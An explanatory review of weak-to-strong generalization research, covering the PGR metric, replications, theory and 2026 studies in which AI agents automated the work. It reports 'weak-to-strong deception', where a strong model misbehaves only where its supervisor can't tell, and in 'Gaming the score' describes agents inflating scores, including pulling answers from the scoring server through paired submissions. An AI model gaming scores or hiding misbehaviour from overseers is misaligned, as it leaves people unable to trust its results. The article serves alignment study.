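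The other difference is that the strong models had probably seen something like the test questions, since simple science questions and their answers are common online. In a test on seven language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as training them, so the ability was easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in anyone's writing, and it may be harder to bring out.

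The researchers partly addressed this second concern by using AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, to supervise newer models pretrained on unlabeled images. The newer models did much better than AlexNet, although their pretraining had not included the task.

The experiments also simplified the problem. The language tasks had only two possible answers, whereas people want AI systems to write code and reports. The researchers did not carry out the last stage of RLHF, which trains a chatbot against the reward model. A reward model with a good PGR might still contain errors that a chatbot could learn to exploit.

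The 2025 forum post extends the concern about pretraining. If the method works by steering a student towards something it has already seen, the student may not exceed the best human performance in the training data. Pretraining data now contains a lot of text written by AI models. A student trained on many answers from models like its supervisor may imitate the supervisor more easily.

The post also argues that the effect must vanish once the gap is wide enough, because a sufficiently capable student can learn any pattern in its supervisor's mistakes. The chess results fit this prediction, but the language results don't, at least over the range Burns and colleagues tested. One of the original researchers told the post's author that they had not been working on the method, because it sometimes fails.

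### Replications and later work

EleutherAI repeated the experiment in 2024 with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Four of its 25 sets of language questions were too easy to be informative. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21, so the basic effect is well supported for questions of this kind.

The improvements did less well. The confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 sets. If it made no difference, the chance of 16 or more wins would be about 1.3%. But tests that also considered the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so some of the losses must have been large compared with the typical gain. The original study had also found little benefit for models of about this size, so EleutherAI's result doesn't contradict the large gains with GPT-4.

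EleutherAI also tried discarding labels that looked wrong, reading answers from the student's internal activity, and having the student relabel its own training data. None of these helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. It also argued that because results vary so much between tasks, developers would need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision to tell whether a superhuman model had generalized well.

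One explanation for the basic effect is that the two models know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right only 70% of the time. This can happen if the teacher fills some gaps in the student's knowledge while the student keeps what it already knew. People and AI systems probably know different things too, which is encouraging, but a model trained on human writing may share many human misconceptions.

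Theorists have looked for conditions under which the effect is guaranteed. According to *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor should be fairly accurate, and its confidence should match how often it is right. Too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student worse. The paper also proves that, for one class of numerical predictions, the student can beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A developer can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, so the result would be very useful if its assumptions held for real systems.

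Much of the other work in 2025 tried to stop students from learning their supervisors' errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) focuses on the quality of both the labels and the questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and adjusts each one's weight as the student learns. By 2026 the literature was sizeable, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites studies on image models, reasoning, trustworthiness and combining weak-to-strong training with debate.

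### What PGR leaves out

PGR depends on the size of the gap as well as on the student's accuracy. In the earlier example, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.05. If the supervisor had scored 78% instead of 60%, the same error would change it by 0.5.

PGR also doesn't compare the student with a simple alternative, which is to train the strong model directly on the correct labels that the weak supervisor learned from. Suppose that this alone would bring the strong model to 75%. The student's 72% would then be worse than using no weak supervisor at all, but its PGR would still be 0.6. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio. It divides the avoidable error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels by the avoidable error of the student. A ratio below 1 means that the strong model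 would have done better without the weak supervisor.

PGR's most serious shortcoming for safety is that it counts all errors alike. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model behaves well on matters its supervisor understands and badly on matters that only the model understands. The concern is that a model with conflicting aims, such as being helpful and being harmless, may compromise on one of them only where the supervisor can't notice.

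The student in the earlier example would have a PGR of 0.6 whether its 280 mistakes were scattered at random or all concerned questions beyond the supervisor's understanding. The supervisor may also be misaligned, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that its misalignment can then spread to the strong model.

### AI agents as the researchers

Problems that can be scored automatically are well suited to AI agents, which can try an idea, check the result and try again. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could write code, train models and share findings on a forum. They had no correct labels, but could send a method's predictions to a server and get back its PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters,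 and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, $18,000 is cheap for research, and less than half the estimated cost of the larger debate study with online judges.

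The agents did best when each began with a different, vaguely worded direction. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made them less successful, because they could no longer run a quick, small test before committing to an idea.

Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the supervisor was most confident, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another, which reached 0.78, estimated how reliable the supervisor was on each kind of example and combined this with the strong model's own guess. Suppose that the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that answer A is better. The supervisor prefers B, and is right 70% of the time on such examples. The chance that A is better is then

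0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

The student therefore trains on a label that leans towards A, although its supervisor chose B. The method repeats this twice, each time using the improved student's guesses to correct the labels.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

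In a larger-scale trial, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that combines the supervisor's label with the model's own guess. That method had scored 0.78, not 0.97.

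The calculation above shows what probably went wrong. On Anthropic's data, the model had only a slight preference for one answer over the other. If its guess is 52% for A instead of 80%, the combined figure is

0.52 × 0.3 / (0.52 × 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.7) ≈ 32%,

which is almost the same as trusting the supervisor. The method then has nothing to correct the labels with. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for the model's opinion, such as letting it reason first, would have produced stronger preferences. They tried only one simple way, so this trial doesn't show that the idea can't work at scale.

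### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained from many random starting points and kept the result that scored best.

The most ingenious trick extracted the correct answers from the scoring server. An agent submitted two versions of its predictions that differed on only one question, and the version with the higher PGR had the right answer to that question. Agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

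Limiting submissions didn't prevent this unless the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of research. Even honest submissions leak some information, because every score depends on the answer key. The winning methods train a student without correct labels, but the agents found those methods by repeatedly getting submissions scored against the key. Nobody could provide such a scoring server for questions beyond human ability, so developers would have to hope that methods found on other questions carried over. The best method did carry over to mathematics and, less well, to code.

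Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They too checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### From one score to many

In their August 2026 work on ten faults in AI models, Chen and colleagues tried to make the score harder to game. Agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, never saw the test questions, and lost credit if the model became less capable. When agents worked on a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

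The agents again did better than people on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. Unlike the agents, these researchers couldn't see how an idea performed and then improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

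One part of the project came closer to the weak-to-strong setting. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. The weaker model designed the training instead of labelling the data, and published tests measured its success. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

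Copies of Opus 4.8 also read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. The agents were Opus 4.8 too, so these copies may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

### What progress on the score shows

The agents' success gives the underinvestment explanation some of its best support. Methods from several years of published work reached a PGR of about 0.2 on these models, and 800 hours of extra effort raised it to 0.97. Arb Research estimates that at most about 20 people had been working on the problem full-time, and evidently nobody had had time to find these large gains.

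But those gains were in the score, and the agents had an answer key to guide them. Anthropic chose the problem because it is "unusually well-suited to automation", and expects the hard part of alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing good tests. If that is right, spending more on agents will produce many methods with high scores, but people will still have to decide which scores to believe, which is the difficulty the checkability explanation describes.

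Bowkis and colleagues classify this kind of project as an early stage of automation, in which agents improve a score while people judge whether the improvement is real and how far it applies. They worry about a later stage, in which agents also invent the measures, as people invented PGR. Research that agents have optimised for human approval would tend to keep the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Wen and colleagues report that they can still understand the agents' methods, and that checking a method takes far less time than inventing one would.

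Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to evaluate research that has no clear score. This would work only if the methods generalized from questions with answers to questions without them. Moving from one set of chatbot preferences to another, on a larger model, was a much smaller change, and the only method tried in that test gave no clear benefit.

The method explanation fits the uneven results of 2023 better than the new ones. The agents reached 0.97 on a preference task, so weak labels must contain enough information about people's preferences for at least some such tasks. A supporter of the method explanation could have concluded otherwise from the low reward-modelling scores, although those came from different models and data.

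A cheap experiment would test whether a strong model copies a person's mistakes more readily than a small model's, which is the first of Burns and colleagues' two concerns. They suggested having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Adults without specialist knowledge could also label expert questions. If each label took a minute, 5,000 would cost about £1,400 at £17 an hour. EleutherAI and Wen's team both used a small model as the supervisor, so their results can't resolve this concern.
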